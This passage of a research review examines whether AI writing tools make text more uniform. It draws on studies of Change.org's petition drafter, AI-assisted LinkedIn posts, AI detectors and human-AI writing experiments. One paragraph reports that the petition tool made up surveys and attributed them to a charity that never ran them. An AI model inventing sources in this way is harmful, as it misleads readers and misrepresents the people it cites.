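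Counting ideas avoids this problem, and by this measure the models look very uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People might do the same, since the comparison is ancient, but neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

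A scoring tool's effect depends as much on the model that judges drafts as on whoever writes them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. They compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models prompted to act as judges. The automated scores matched average human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good, and also when people disagreed. Some of this drop is a statistical effect, since nearly equal human ratings leave little variation to predict. But the automated judges also gave different scores to answers people liked equally. This matters for homogenization because a tool that ranks drafts with such a judge will favour the same ones for every user.

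### Different audiences for different writers

Companies can reply that users don't all write for the same simulated reader. Grammarly gives the example of a marketing director who checks how the CEO and the sales team will react to a product announcement. Artificial Societies' LinkedIn tool simulated each user's own audience. Writers who revise for different readers could make their texts less alike.

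The companies' descriptions of these tools include no measurements of variety, so they don't show whether this happens. El and Zou trained models for two kinds of audience but compared only the votes and the flagged content, not how similar the texts were. Schaeffer and colleagues have the closest evidence, although they gave the model the persona of a writer, not a reader. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the pooled answers (roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary) rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. A new persona may therefore change the wording of texts much more than their content.

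The effect of custom audiences would also depend on how many people use them. Suppose a tool offers ten audiences, and texts revised for the same audience have an average similarity of 0.8, while texts revised for different audiences average 0.5. If users spread evenly over the ten, the average similarity between pairs of texts in a large collection is 0.53. If 70% of users write for one audience and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, it is 0.65. Reader Reactions infers an audience unless the user picks one, so many writers may end up with a common default such as "manager" or "client".

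## The AI petition writer on Change.org

Change.org, a website where people write and sign petitions, has an AI tool that drafts petitions but does not score them. The Transparency Project, a British charity, tried an early version. The user typed two lines, one completing the sentence "I want to" and one explaining why the issue was personal. An OpenAI language model then wrote a full petition, which the user could edit or publish.

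The tool still matters here because its drafts had features associated with success in earlier petitions, such as greater length and a more varied vocabulary. A scorer trained on those petitions would probably have pushed writers the same way. Readers' responses may also have shaped the drafts more directly, because Change.org tested versions of the tool with different prompts for about six months in 2023 and may have kept the one that drew the most signatures. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, couldn't check this because they had no access to the company's internal data. They measured what happened to petitions once people could use the tool.

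### Ten weeks with and without the tool

The United States, Britain and Canada got full access to the tool in October 2023. Australia got it in mid-December, a delay that Change.org employees attributed to internal logistics. For ten weeks, Australians used the site without the tool while people in three otherwise similar countries had it. Corpus and colleagues compared 277,496 English-language petitions from the four countries, leaving out the months of testing.

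Corpus and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which takes the change after the launch in countries with the tool and subtracts the change over the same period in Australia, which didn't have it. The subtraction is meant to separate the tool's effect from other changes that autumn, such as the news and the spread of ChatGPT. In an invented example, if the share of petitions reaching ten signatures falls from 38% to 31% in the countries with the tool and from 36% to 34% in Australia, the estimated effect is a fall of five percentage points.

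The method assumes that without the tool all the countries would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly, but the countries had similar trends before the launch, and a test using a false launch date in October 2022 found no effect. The results were also similar when Corpus and colleagues compared the United States with a weighted mix of Australia, New Zealand and India. The main estimates still use only Australia for comparison, so an unusual event there during those weeks could distort them.

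### Longer petitions that resembled one another

Access to the tool added about 55 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long. The reading level rose by 1.5 grades, from grade 8. Vocabulary within each petition also became more varied, with the average share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch rising by 0.049, from about 0.8.

Access to the tool made petitions more alike. Corpus and colleagues calculated the mean pairwise similarity of all petitions posted in the same country and week, and access raised it by 0.055 from an average of 0.583, or about 9%. The mix of topics barely changed, so people don't seem to have turned to fewer causes. Each petition could look richer even as the collection became more uniform, as with the short stories Doshi and Hauser studied.

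Petition titles show some of this convergence. Before the tool was introduced, their most common verbs included "stop" and "let". Afterwards, words like "implement" and "establish" became much more common. The share of titles containing "implement" rose from under 1% to between 4% and 5%, and in Australia the jump came in December, when people there got the tool.

The increase of 0.055 is an average that includes many pairs in which at least one petition didn't come from the tool. In the countries with access, a classifier that Corpus and colleagues built flagged 58% of petitions as AI-generated. If the tool wrote all of those, it wrote both petitions in about a third of random pairs. If only those pairs became more alike, their similarity must have risen by about 0.16. Some of that rise could come from length and layout, which tend to be similar across the tool's drafts. Corpus and colleagues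 didn't check the result with a word-based measure of similarity between petitions, although the change in title verbs also suggests that petitions became more alike.

This is unusually direct evidence that an AI writing tool can make published text more alike on a real platform. The number of people writing petitions didn't detectably change, so the tool seems to have replaced human wording more than it added petitions. Petitions are public web pages that a crawler could collect for a pretraining corpus, but Corpus and colleagues didn't test whether this happened or what a model would learn from them.

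A shared tool can also change everyone's writing at once. When Change.org briefly switched to a different language model in mid-2024, petitions became much shorter.

### Better writing without more support

Longer, more polished petitions didn't attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days, the main outcome Corpus and colleagues chose in advance, fell by 1.11 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.12 points to a rise of 1.90. The share reaching ten signatures fell by 4.65 points, with an interval from 1.55 to 7.74.

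Before the tool was introduced, only 38% of petitions got even ten signatures. On the current site, the tenth signature also triggers a notification to the petition's assigned decision-maker, such as a council or company, according to *How Change.org Works for Petition Starters and Campaigns* (2026).

The evidence that the tool failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. An appendix table lists the fall in petitions reaching ten signatures as 5.20 percentage points instead of 4.65. Neither outcome changed significantly once Corpus and colleagues adjusted for characteristics of the petitions and their authors. The size of the fall is also a little hard to believe. The classifier flagged 18% of Australian petitions as AI-generated, 40 points fewer than in the countries with access. If those extra AI petitions caused the whole fall, using the tool must have cut a petition's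 chance of reaching ten signatures by about 12 percentage points.

Bad writing doesn't explain the result. Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions from before and after the launch on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 2.73 to 3.43 for writing quality and from 2.46 to 3.12 for persuasiveness. But the students didn't belong to the petitioners' communities, so they could judge whether an argument sounded convincing more easily than whether it was true or mattered locally.

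### Good writing stopped predicting success

Before the launch, petitions that raters scored higher were more likely to succeed, but this relationship weakened afterwards. The table shows how much one extra point from the raters multiplied a petition's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A value of 1 would mean the rating did not predict success.

| Rating | Outcome | Before the tool | With the tool | p-value for the change |
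|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | Comment within 30 days | 2.41 | 1.19 | 0.027 |
| Persuasiveness | Ten signatures | 2.83 | 1.49 | 0.029 |
| Writing quality | Comment within 30 days | 1.52 | 0.88 | 0.086 |
| Writing quality | Ten signatures | 1.86 | 1.22 | 0.146 |

In one row the relationship reversed, and better-written petitions were less likely to receive a comment. But neither change for writing quality is statistically significant, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

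The same weakening appears in a much larger set of 438,674 petitions. Before the tool, longer petitions were more likely to receive a comment. With the tool, extra length stopped helping once a petition reached the range the tool usually produces, roughly 100 to 250 words. Reading level and varied vocabulary similarly lost predictive value.

### Why cheap effort tells readers less

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how a demanding action can reveal something that other people can't see. If a polished petition is worth an hour of work to anyone who posts one, a committed author who knows the subject and can write it in 30 minutes will bother, but a casual author who needs 90 minutes won't. Polish therefore shows commitment. If a tool cuts the time to two minutes for both, both will post polished petitions, and polish will no longer distinguish them.

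Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) apply this idea to AI more broadly in *Undermining Mental Proof*. They argue that people prove hidden facts, such as sincere intentions, through visible actions, and that AI can weaken the proof by making those actions easy.

A petition's text can lose its predictive value this way even if readers never think about the author's effort. Suppose 30 of 100 authors are committed enough to share their petitions widely. Assume that 70% of committed authors and 20% of the others reach ten signatures, however well they write. If 24 committed authors and 14 others write polished petitions, 52% of the polished petitions succeed, compared with 25% of the plain ones. If a tool then makes all 100 petitions polished, 35% succeed, the same overall rate as before, and polish no longer predicts which ones will.

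These numbers are invented, and real writing surely has some effect on readers. But the example reproduces most of what Corpus and colleagues found without assuming a fault in the tool. It may also fit petitions better than Spence's version does. Corpus and colleagues think that few people browse Change.org looking for causes and that most signers arrive through friends, social media or the news. A long, careful petition may have been a sign that its author would go on to promote it.

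Job applications provide clearer evidence that text loses its value as a signal when it becomes easy to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where they could measure how long workers spent on each one. Before language models became common, workers who spent more time on a proposal generally tailored it better to the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, but by 2024 it helped only as much as bidding $15 less.

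Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that workers spent longer on were less tailored. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether a hired worker would finish with a five-star rating. Time spent still predicted this, but employers couldn't see it. Tailoring scores were more spread out than before, so a feature can lose its value as a signal even when texts don't all look the same.

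Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of that tool among applicants for internet marketing jobs and for jobs using PHP, a programming language for websites. The link between tailoring a letter and being contacted by the employer weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, but the result suggests that people who tailor their own letters can also lose credit for it. Employers gave more weight to workers' past reviews, which are harder to fake.

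All this is a problem for engagement scores trained on old data. A model trained on petitions from 2022 would learn that long petitions do well and would keep recommending length after everyone was writing long petitions, much as Goodhart's law predicts. Galdin and Silbert avoided this mistake by not training their measure of tailoring on which proposals had won jobs, since the features of winning proposals depended on how much effort writing took at the time.

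Each pair in Meta's training data for AdLlama contained two versions of an ad from the same advertiser, so differences in commitment between advertisers can't explain why one version beat the other. Such differences could explain why one person's petition did better than another's, and they could also distort any score that compares a draft with other people's successful posts.

### What else could have held petitions back

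Corpus and colleagues suggest that the tool may have improved the wording of petitions without improving their substance. Titles became slightly less concrete, and two lines of input give a model little to work with, so it sometimes made up details. One woman contacted The Transparency Project, a charity, to check a survey that her AI-written petition attributed to it. The charity had never run the survey. When the charity tried the tool, the third draft included another survey that it couldn't trace.

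The share of petitions naming a decision-maker also fell, from 21% before the tool to 11% afterwards. This might be because authors had thought less about who could solve their problem. But the share with topic tags rose from 62% to nearly 100% over the same period, so the cause may instead be a redesign of Change.org's form.

Readers could also have suspected that AI wrote the petitions and trusted them less. This seems less likely for late 2023, because Change.org didn't tell readers that a petition might be AI-written and didn't advertise the tool on its home page. Some readers may have recognized the style anyway, but Corpus and colleagues have no data on what readers suspected.

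Corpus and colleagues also suggest that people felt less attached to petitions they hadn't written and promoted them less. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Dhillon and colleagues that fits this idea. Paragraph-length AI suggestions improved people's writing but reduced their sense of owning it. Cui and colleagues found that workers on Freelancer.com sent more than 75% of AI-written letters within a minute of generating them. Weaker promotion is probably the most plausible explanation for a real fall in signatures, since petitions depend so heavily on sharing. But Corpus and colleagues couldn't test this explanation because they couldn't observe sharing.

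Among 4,553 people who wrote a second petition at least six months after their first, those who gained access to the AI writer in between wrote second petitions an estimated 1.39 times as long as their first. The ratio was 1.06 for people whose access hadn't changed. The tool therefore changed how the same people wrote, and an influx of new authors can't explain the longer petitions.

The data on repeat authors are weaker evidence that the tool hurt petitions. Among people who gained access between their first and second petitions, the share of petitions receiving a comment fell from 30% to 25%, an odds ratio of 0.709. The ratio was 0.871 for people who had no access either time, and the difference between the two declines was not significant. The steepest decline, a ratio of 0.595, was among people who had the tool both times, so gaining access can't have caused it. People may be more likely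 to return after an unusually successful first petition, in which case the second would tend to do worse with or without AI. The tool also didn't appear to help weaker campaigners, since people whose first petition had received no comment did no better the second time if they had access.

### The tool since 2023

Corpus and colleagues measured access to the tool rather than each person's use of it, and their main estimates cover only ten weeks with a model from 2023. Current models write much better. *How to start a petition using ChatGPT* describes a Change.org plugin that asks follow-up questions about the location, the urgency of the problem and the author's personal connection to it before writing a draft. More specific input could make petitions more convincing and less alike.

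AI drafting has also become harder to avoid. In *How to start a petition*, Chandrasekar describes it as the default on Change.org, with "Write your own" as the alternative. If most authors accept the default, a larger share of petitions than in 2023 will come from the same model, and readers will have even less reason to take a polished petition as a sign of effort.

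## AI-assisted posts and engagement on LinkedIn

Change.org's AI tool made petitions longer without winning them more support. On LinkedIn, Microsoft's social network for professionals, AI-assisted posts were also longer, but they got slightly more engagement than the same users' other posts. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports this from 995,629 public posts that 420,288 users published between June 2025 and February 2026. Users chose when to use AI, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the delayed launch of Change.org's tool in Australia.

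### Scoring posts for AI writing

Wu and colleagues couldn't observe who had used AI, so they ran every post through EditLens, an AI detector (a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote or edited a text). EditLens gives a post a probability for each of four classes, numbered from 0 for human-written to 3 for AI-generated. The AI score is the average class number, weighted by these probabilities and divided by three, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, the score is (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.63.

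A middling score is hard to interpret. A post gets 0.5 if the two middle classes each have a probability of 50%, which suggests some AI editing, but also if all four classes are equally likely, which means the detector's output is uninformative. The recent posts averaged 0.504. Posts from before ChatGPT should have scored near zero, but they averaged 0.390, and EditLens put 6.6% of them in its AI-generated class. The score is therefore better for comparing large numbers of posts than for judging any one of them. A difference of 0.1 is large here, since the averages for the two periods differ by only 0.114.

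### Comparing authors with themselves

People who use AI a lot differ from those who use it little. The fifth of authors with the highest average scores wrote less about politics, posted more often and more often asked readers to share or comment. They may also have had different audiences, which Wu and colleagues couldn't fully adjust for because follower counts were missing for 63% of posts.

Comparing handwritten and AI-assisted posts across authors can be very misleading. In an invented example, an executive with a huge following gets 1,000 reactions to a handwritten post and 1,100 to an AI-assisted one, while a consultant with a small following gets 50 and 55. If the executive writes nine posts by hand and one with AI, and the consultant does the reverse, the handwritten posts average 905 reactions and the AI-assisted ones about 160. These averages make AI assistance look harmful, although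 each author got 10% more reactions with it.

Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each post with the same author's other posts. They had 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors with at least two posts each. A post that scored 0.1 higher than its author's average got 1.5% more engagement (reactions plus comments) and 1.9% more comments. When they instead compared all posts with no adjustments, a score 0.1 higher went with 1.2% less engagement.

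The gain is small, about one more reaction or comment on the median post, which got 76. It also might not come from AI. Someone may write a quick comment on the news by hand but ask a chatbot to polish the announcement of a new job, which friends would congratulate them on anyway. Comparing posts by the same author removes stable differences between people, but not differences between one person's occasions for posting.

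### Authors whose scores changed

Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors with at least four posts, comparing the first half of each author's posting period with the second. Authors whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half. Those whose score fell by at least 0.1 got 6.4% less, and those whose score barely changed got 1.9% more.

The loss for authors whose scores fell was more consistent across samples than the gain for authors whose scores rose. Compared with authors whose scores barely changed, the loss was 8.1% in the main sample and 10.4% when Wu and colleagues included everyone with at least one post in each half. The gain was 3.7% in the main sample but only 0.9% in the larger one, and the 0.9% could easily be due to chance.

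It's also doubtful that these groups show people taking up or giving up AI. The average score rose from 0.412 to 0.579 for the 6,616 authors in one group and fell from 0.580 to 0.414 for the 6,314 in the other. Steady adoption should have produced many more rises than falls. The typical author had only seven posts, so two or three unusual ones in either half could produce a change of this size. Much of the result may be the same link between a post's score and its engagement, measured in averages.

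Authors whose scores rose posted 10.7% more often in the second half and wrote 22.8% more words in total. If AI causes people to publish more, it increases the amount of AI-edited text a later model could learn from, even if no single post does better.

### Why AI-assisted posts did better

Ten simple features of the posts accounted for 92.4% of the association between AI scores and engagement. Wu and colleagues calculated each feature's contribution by multiplying its association with the AI score by its association with engagement. For length, these values were 0.291 and 0.31, and their product is about 0.09, or 60% of the total association of 0.152.

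| Feature | Posts with a score 0.1 higher | Link with engagement | Share of the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.0% longer | 24% more for a post twice as long | 59.9% |
| Links | 11.9% less likely to have one | 17% less with a link | 34.0% |
| Requests to comment, share or follow, and closing questions | More requests, fewer closing questions | More with requests, less with closing questions | 4.8% |
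| Bulleted lines, emoji and hashtags | More bullets and emoji, fewer hashtags | Slightly less with each | −3.2% |
| Positive sentiment | Slightly less positive | More for positive posts | −3.1% |

A negative share means that the feature would have made AI-assisted posts do worse.

Explicit requests for engagement, such as "Repost to help your network", play a smaller part than the paper's summary suggests. Almost half of the 4.8% comes from closing questions, which did badly and were less common in AI-assisted posts. A post that asked for comments still got about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts, but only 3.1% of posts asked for them.

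Once Wu and colleagues held all ten features constant, the AI score no longer predicted engagement, although it was still associated with slightly more comments. Readers apparently didn't punish or reward AI-assisted posts for sounding like AI, or at least not enough to show up in the data.

### What a scoring tool could learn

A scoring tool trained on LinkedIn posts would probably pick up the same patterns, because length and links are among the easiest features of a text to measure. Based on the study's estimates, making a post 50% longer and deleting its link would raise the tool's predicted engagement by about 37%, whatever the topic, so the tool would give every user that advice.

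The advice might not work. People may write longer posts when they have more to tell, in which case padding a thin post would raise its score but bore its readers. Posts with links might do worse because LinkedIn shows them to fewer people, or because readers click through and never return to react. The study can't separate these two explanations.

Wu and colleagues also didn't look for scoring tools, and EditLens can't distinguish a post that someone revised for a higher engagement score from one that a chatbot tidied up. They didn't measure homogenization either, and a preference for long posts without links doesn't necessarily make posts more similar in wording or ideas. The study is relevant to why people might publish AI-edited text, but it doesn't show whether that text reaches a pretraining corpus or changes a model.

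Two of the study's seven authors, James He and Felix Wallis, work at Artificial Societies, the company that built a tool for testing LinkedIn posts on simulated readers. The paper lists their affiliation but has no statement on competing interests. A company that helps people write posts with AI could benefit from the finding that such posts do well, which is a reason to want an independent replication. However, the paper reports its methods in detail and states that its results are correlational.

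### How many posts are AI-written

Pangram, which developed EditLens with other researchers, has published the best-known estimate of how many LinkedIn posts are AI-generated. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, users of Pangram's browser extension agreed to share results for the posts they scrolled past, which gave about a million posts from five platforms over two months. Pangram classified 41% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words as fully AI-generated. Shibu (2026), in *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?*, gives 29% for long posts on X and 13% on Reddit. LinkedIn accounted for only a third of the posts Pangram scanned but 62% of those it flagged, according to PPC Land.

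Pangram's chief executive thinks these figures are too low, because people who install an AI detector probably avoid accounts that post AI text. The figures could also be too high, if people install a detector because their feeds are full of AI text. The chief executive puts the rate of false alarms at one in 10,000, far below the 6.6% that Wu and colleagues found with EditLens on old LinkedIn posts.

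Another detection company, Originality.ai, reported that 81% of 5,000 LinkedIn posts from July 2026 showed more than moderate AI use. Pangram's 41% covers only posts that AI wrote entirely, so the two figures are compatible. Wu and colleagues' data allow a rougher estimate for an earlier period and for posts as short as 50 words. EditLens classified 23.2% of the recent posts as AI-generated. If it wrongly flagged recent human posts as often as it did posts from before ChatGPT, at least 18% were AI-generated.

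Shibu reports that LinkedIn disputed the detection companies' findings but gave no comparable figures. It may not have any, since it has said that it keeps no record of posts people write or edit with AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Has Silently Taken Over LinkedIn*.

### LinkedIn's retreat from AI writing

LinkedIn used to offer AI help with posts. *LinkedIn Rolls Out Generative AI Tools to Write Posts* (2023) describes a tool that turned a description of at least 30 words into a draft. The feature that polished members' own posts was less popular than Ryan Roslansky, then LinkedIn's chief executive, had expected. Entrepreneur reports that he attributed this to people's fear of damaging their professional reputation if others noticed the AI.

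In May 2026 LinkedIn began acting against generic AI posts. It would stop recommending them to other users but leave them visible to the author's connections and followers, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*. At the time, LinkedIn's post editor still had a large "rewrite with AI" button. At the end of July, LinkedIn gave readers a way to flag such posts and replaced its "enhance your post" tool with a proofreader meant to preserve the writer's voice (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*).

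LinkedIn's Laura Lorenzetti told Social Media Today that members may write with AI as long as their posts represent their own voice and perspectives. Egypt Independent's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026) carries a CNN interview of 18 October with Dan Roth, LinkedIn's editor-in-chief. The article paraphrases his view that AI posts "all start to sound the same". Roth also described users who run a post through a chatbot, see it perform poorly and ask his team why.

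Roth's account seems to conflict with the study, but people whose AI posts did well have no reason to ask his team for help. The study's data also end in February, before LinkedIn announced these measures. In November the company acted against AI-generated comments too (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*).

### How ranking could reverse the incentive

A post's engagement depends on how many people see it, which LinkedIn controls much of, and on how they respond. Because the advantage of AI-assisted posts is small, a modest penalty could cancel it. Suppose AI help raises engagement by 5%, and a post that LinkedIn flags as generic loses half its engagement. If LinkedIn flags one in ten AI-assisted posts and no others, their average engagement is 1.05 × 0.95, or 99.75% of what they would have got without AI.

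A rule has this effect only if it changes the ranking. According to Search Engine Journal, LinkedIn may not widely recommend posts that ask for likes, shares or comments without adding anything useful. Yet in Wu and colleagues' data, posts with such requests still got more engagement. Either most of them counted as useful or the penalty was too weak to matter.

The newer measures may be stronger. LinkedIn says views of posts it classifies as AI slop have fallen by 40%, but that figure would miss any AI post its classifier failed to recognize. Kitson (2026), in *LinkedIn says it has reduced AI slop by 40%*, notes that the company won't explain exactly how readers' reports affect a post. Repeating the comparison within authors on posts published after July 2026 would show whether AI-assisted posts have lost their advantage.

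Penalties could also change the style of AI-assisted posts without making people use less AI. A scoring tool trained on newer posts could learn to avoid whatever the classifier catches. Authors could do the same without a tool, because LinkedIn has announced private warnings for people whose posts seem "inauthentic", according to SiliconANGLE. An author could revise until the warnings stop, much as users of CoSchedule's headline tool revise until their score rises, and every author on the platform would be revising for the same classifier.

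How that classifier affects variety depends on what it penalizes. If it mainly catches familiar phrases, such as "it's not X, it's Y", authors may all switch to the same replacements. But LinkedIn also says it looks for posts that repeat existing ideas without adding anything. A penalty for repeating other people's posts would work more like the diversity reward in Baidu's *RELATE* and could make posts less alike.

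## Experiments with people writing alongside a model

In an experiment, researchers can assign AI help at random or have the same people write with and without it, which they can't do when studying LinkedIn posts. This lets them test whether a tool changes what people write. None of the experiments described here followed the texts into a training corpus.

### A base model and a tuned one

In 2023, Padmakumar and He hired 38 writers from the freelancing site Upwork to write opinion essays of about 300 words. In each session, a writer produced three essays on different topics: one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned using human feedback. When working with a model, the writer could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or reject them. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten on each of ten topics for each way of writing.

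The writers relied about equally on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, accepting about 70% of suggestions from each. The model supplied 36% of the characters in the GPT-3 essays and 32% in the InstructGPT essays. But only InstructGPT made the essays detectably more alike. Padmakumar and He had another language model summarize each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much the wording of those points overlapped between essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT, an increase of about 8% over writing alone. The share of five-word sequences that repeated one already in the collection rose from 0.9% for people writing alone to 2.3% with InstructGPT.

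People can use the same model without writing alike. Everyone in the GPT-3 condition took plenty of text from the model, yet their essays stayed about as varied as before. InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied and account for most of the convergence. The parts that people wrote themselves were no more alike than usual.

The most likely explanation is tuning on human feedback, perhaps through typicality bias. If so, the result is a reason to worry about scoring tools, since training a writing model on clicks or likes also tunes it on human reactions. But Padmakumar and He tested only one model of each kind, and the two may have differed in other ways. The GPT-3 condition also fell between the other two on most measures, so a larger experiment might have found a small effect for GPT-3 too.

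### The average effect

A model can make people's writing more alike by giving them only ideas and none of the wording, as happened in Doshi and Hauser's experiment with short stories.

De Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies of people working with generative AI in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026). A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, meaning that AI-assisted work was more similar by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 59% chance that a randomly chosen AI-assisted text resembles the rest of its group more than a randomly chosen unassisted text resembles the rest of its own. The effect is small, and the paper reports that publication bias doesn't explain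 it.

The effect was strongest in tasks with a narrow aim. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of suggesting ways to improve public transport, as opposed to listing creative uses for a paperclip. Writing a headline or an ad is also a narrow task, so the effect there might be larger than average, though this is an extrapolation. A few studies also found that people's ideas remained more similar after they stopped using AI. If that holds up, AI tools could also affect text that people write without them.

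The studies compared people using AI with people working alone, so their average cannot show whether adding a score to an AI assistant would make its users' writing more alike.

### Paying for quality or originality

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* comes closest to testing how people write for a score. Jo and Raghavan varied what writers expected to be paid for. In the first of two preregistered trials, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half the people in each trial could chat freely with GPT-5 mini while writing, and the other half wrote alone.

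Jo and Raghavan told half of each group that everyone who met a rubric's standard for technical quality would earn a bonus. They told the other half that only the most original entries would earn one. Everyone received the same bonus, but nobody knew this while writing.

Most people with access to the model asked it for at least one complete draft, and these drafts were very alike. Many of the stories opened with "I woke up". People then changed the drafts a great deal. The model's first drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the submitted texts, on average across the embedding-based measures. After editing, AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than texts by people writing alone in 19 of 28 comparisons using embeddings.

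People paid for originality wrote more varied pitches with AI than people paid for quality did, on six of seven embedding-based measures. The stories mostly showed the same pattern, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Even when paid for originality, people using AI wrote less varied texts than people working alone.

The difference seems to come mainly from how much of the model's text people kept. Jo and Raghavan estimated this from the share of short word sequences in each final text that had first appeared in the model's replies. For the pitches, the median was 87% among people paid for quality and 67% among those paid for originality. Story writers who kept little AI text produced stories about as varied as those of people working alone. But people chose how much to keep, so those who kept less may have been more inventive writers anyway.

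Story writers who were paid for originality spent up to 50% longer composing their prompts, but variety did not increase by a comparable amount. People with more experience of AI kept more of its text, so familiarity with these tools may not protect variety.

Pitches written for originality were more original but scored somewhat lower on technical quality, as judged by a language model. Among pitches with the same quality score, those written for originality were still more varied, so lower quality doesn't fully explain the added variety.

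A social media user who follows an engagement score is somewhere between these two groups. Like the people paid for originality, the user competes with other writers, in this case for readers' limited attention. But the tool scores everyone's drafts by the same criteria, as the quality rubric did. The experiment suggests that such criteria would remove less of the model's sameness than a reward for standing out would. It can't show which part of the reward made the difference, because the two groups differed both in what earned a bonus and in whether they had to compete for it.

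### Essays that seemed to stay varied

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of variety among people using AI. In the experiment, 398 people each wrote at least 200 words about the four-day working week, drawing on summaries of four sources. Some wrote alone, while others used one of three versions of an assistant built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model also wrote 100 essays by itself.

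They measured semantic dispersion, the average squared distance between each essay's embedding e and the group's average embedding μ:

D = (1/n) × Σ ‖e − μ‖².

Dispersion was 0.179 for people writing alone, 0.187 or 0.188 for people using the assistant, depending on the version, and 0.065 for essays the model wrote by itself. If the embeddings have length one, dispersion is almost exactly one minus the mean pairwise similarity, so the average similarity would be about 0.82 among essays by people writing alone and 0.93 among the model's own.

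Some of that gap may come from length, since the model's essays were nearly twice as long as those by people writing alone. Su, Rimell and colleagues caution that the overlapping confidence intervals don't show that the groups of human writers were equally varied. Everyone worked from the same four summaries, which may have made even the unaided essays fairly similar and limited how much more similar the assistant could make them.

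The measure may also miss some similarity between essays. When people wrote with an ordinary chatbot, an average of 47% of an essay's words came from passages copied from the chatbot's replies. But 29% of the essays contained no copied passage of eight words or more, so the average among the rest was about 66%. A mixture of essays with and without copied text can be as dispersed as a collection with none, because the distance between the two groups makes up for the similarity among the essays with copied text.

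A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 26% of the essays in the chatbot group were like the model's own and the other 74% were like those of people writing alone. This mixture would match the group's average position along the main direction in which the essays' embeddings varied. The dispersion within the two kinds of essay would average

0.26 × 0.065 + 0.74 × 0.179 = 0.149.

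Along that main direction, the centres of the two kinds are 0.413 apart, which adds

0.26 × 0.74 × 0.413² = 0.033.

The total is 0.182, slightly higher than for people writing alone, even though a quarter of the essays would form one tight cluster. The real essays probably didn't divide this neatly, but when the researchers plotted them, some of those written with the chatbot fell near the model's own. Counting near-duplicates would show whether such a cluster exists.

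### Changing how the assistant helps

Su, Rimell and colleagues designed one version of their assistant to make people think before it wrote for them. It offered only coaching until the draft contained a position and an argument for it, after which it would write text on request. People using this version copied 27% of their words from the assistant, compared with 47% for the ordinary chatbot. They also spent about five minutes longer writing.

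In another version, the assistant began writing text after a set time, regardless of what the person had done, and the share of copied words was 25%. Starting with a coach may therefore be enough to make people copy less, regardless of the effort itself. Neither version clearly increased dispersion compared with the ordinary chatbot.

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) compared people writing alone, with one assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles. For an argumentative essay, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The average similarity between the essays' key points was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

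The rise with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one and two assistants was not (p = 0.065). Two assistants may therefore preserve variety, but the evidence is weak. The pair also used models from two companies, Claude and ChatGPT, so any benefit could come from mixing models instead of from the assistants' roles. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one. Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays, which could have affected the comparison if dropouts differed between the groups.

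*Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using 300 story plots that a model wrote while playing ten different characters. Giving people these varied plots may be another way to preserve the diversity of their stories. A writing tool could do something similar by giving different users different starting ideas.

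The order in which people and AI work also matters. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along a chain in which one contributor planned, another wrote, and others reviewed and revised the draft twice. People did every job in some chains, GPT-4 Turbo did every job in others, and in the rest people did only one kind of job. The researchers measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt.

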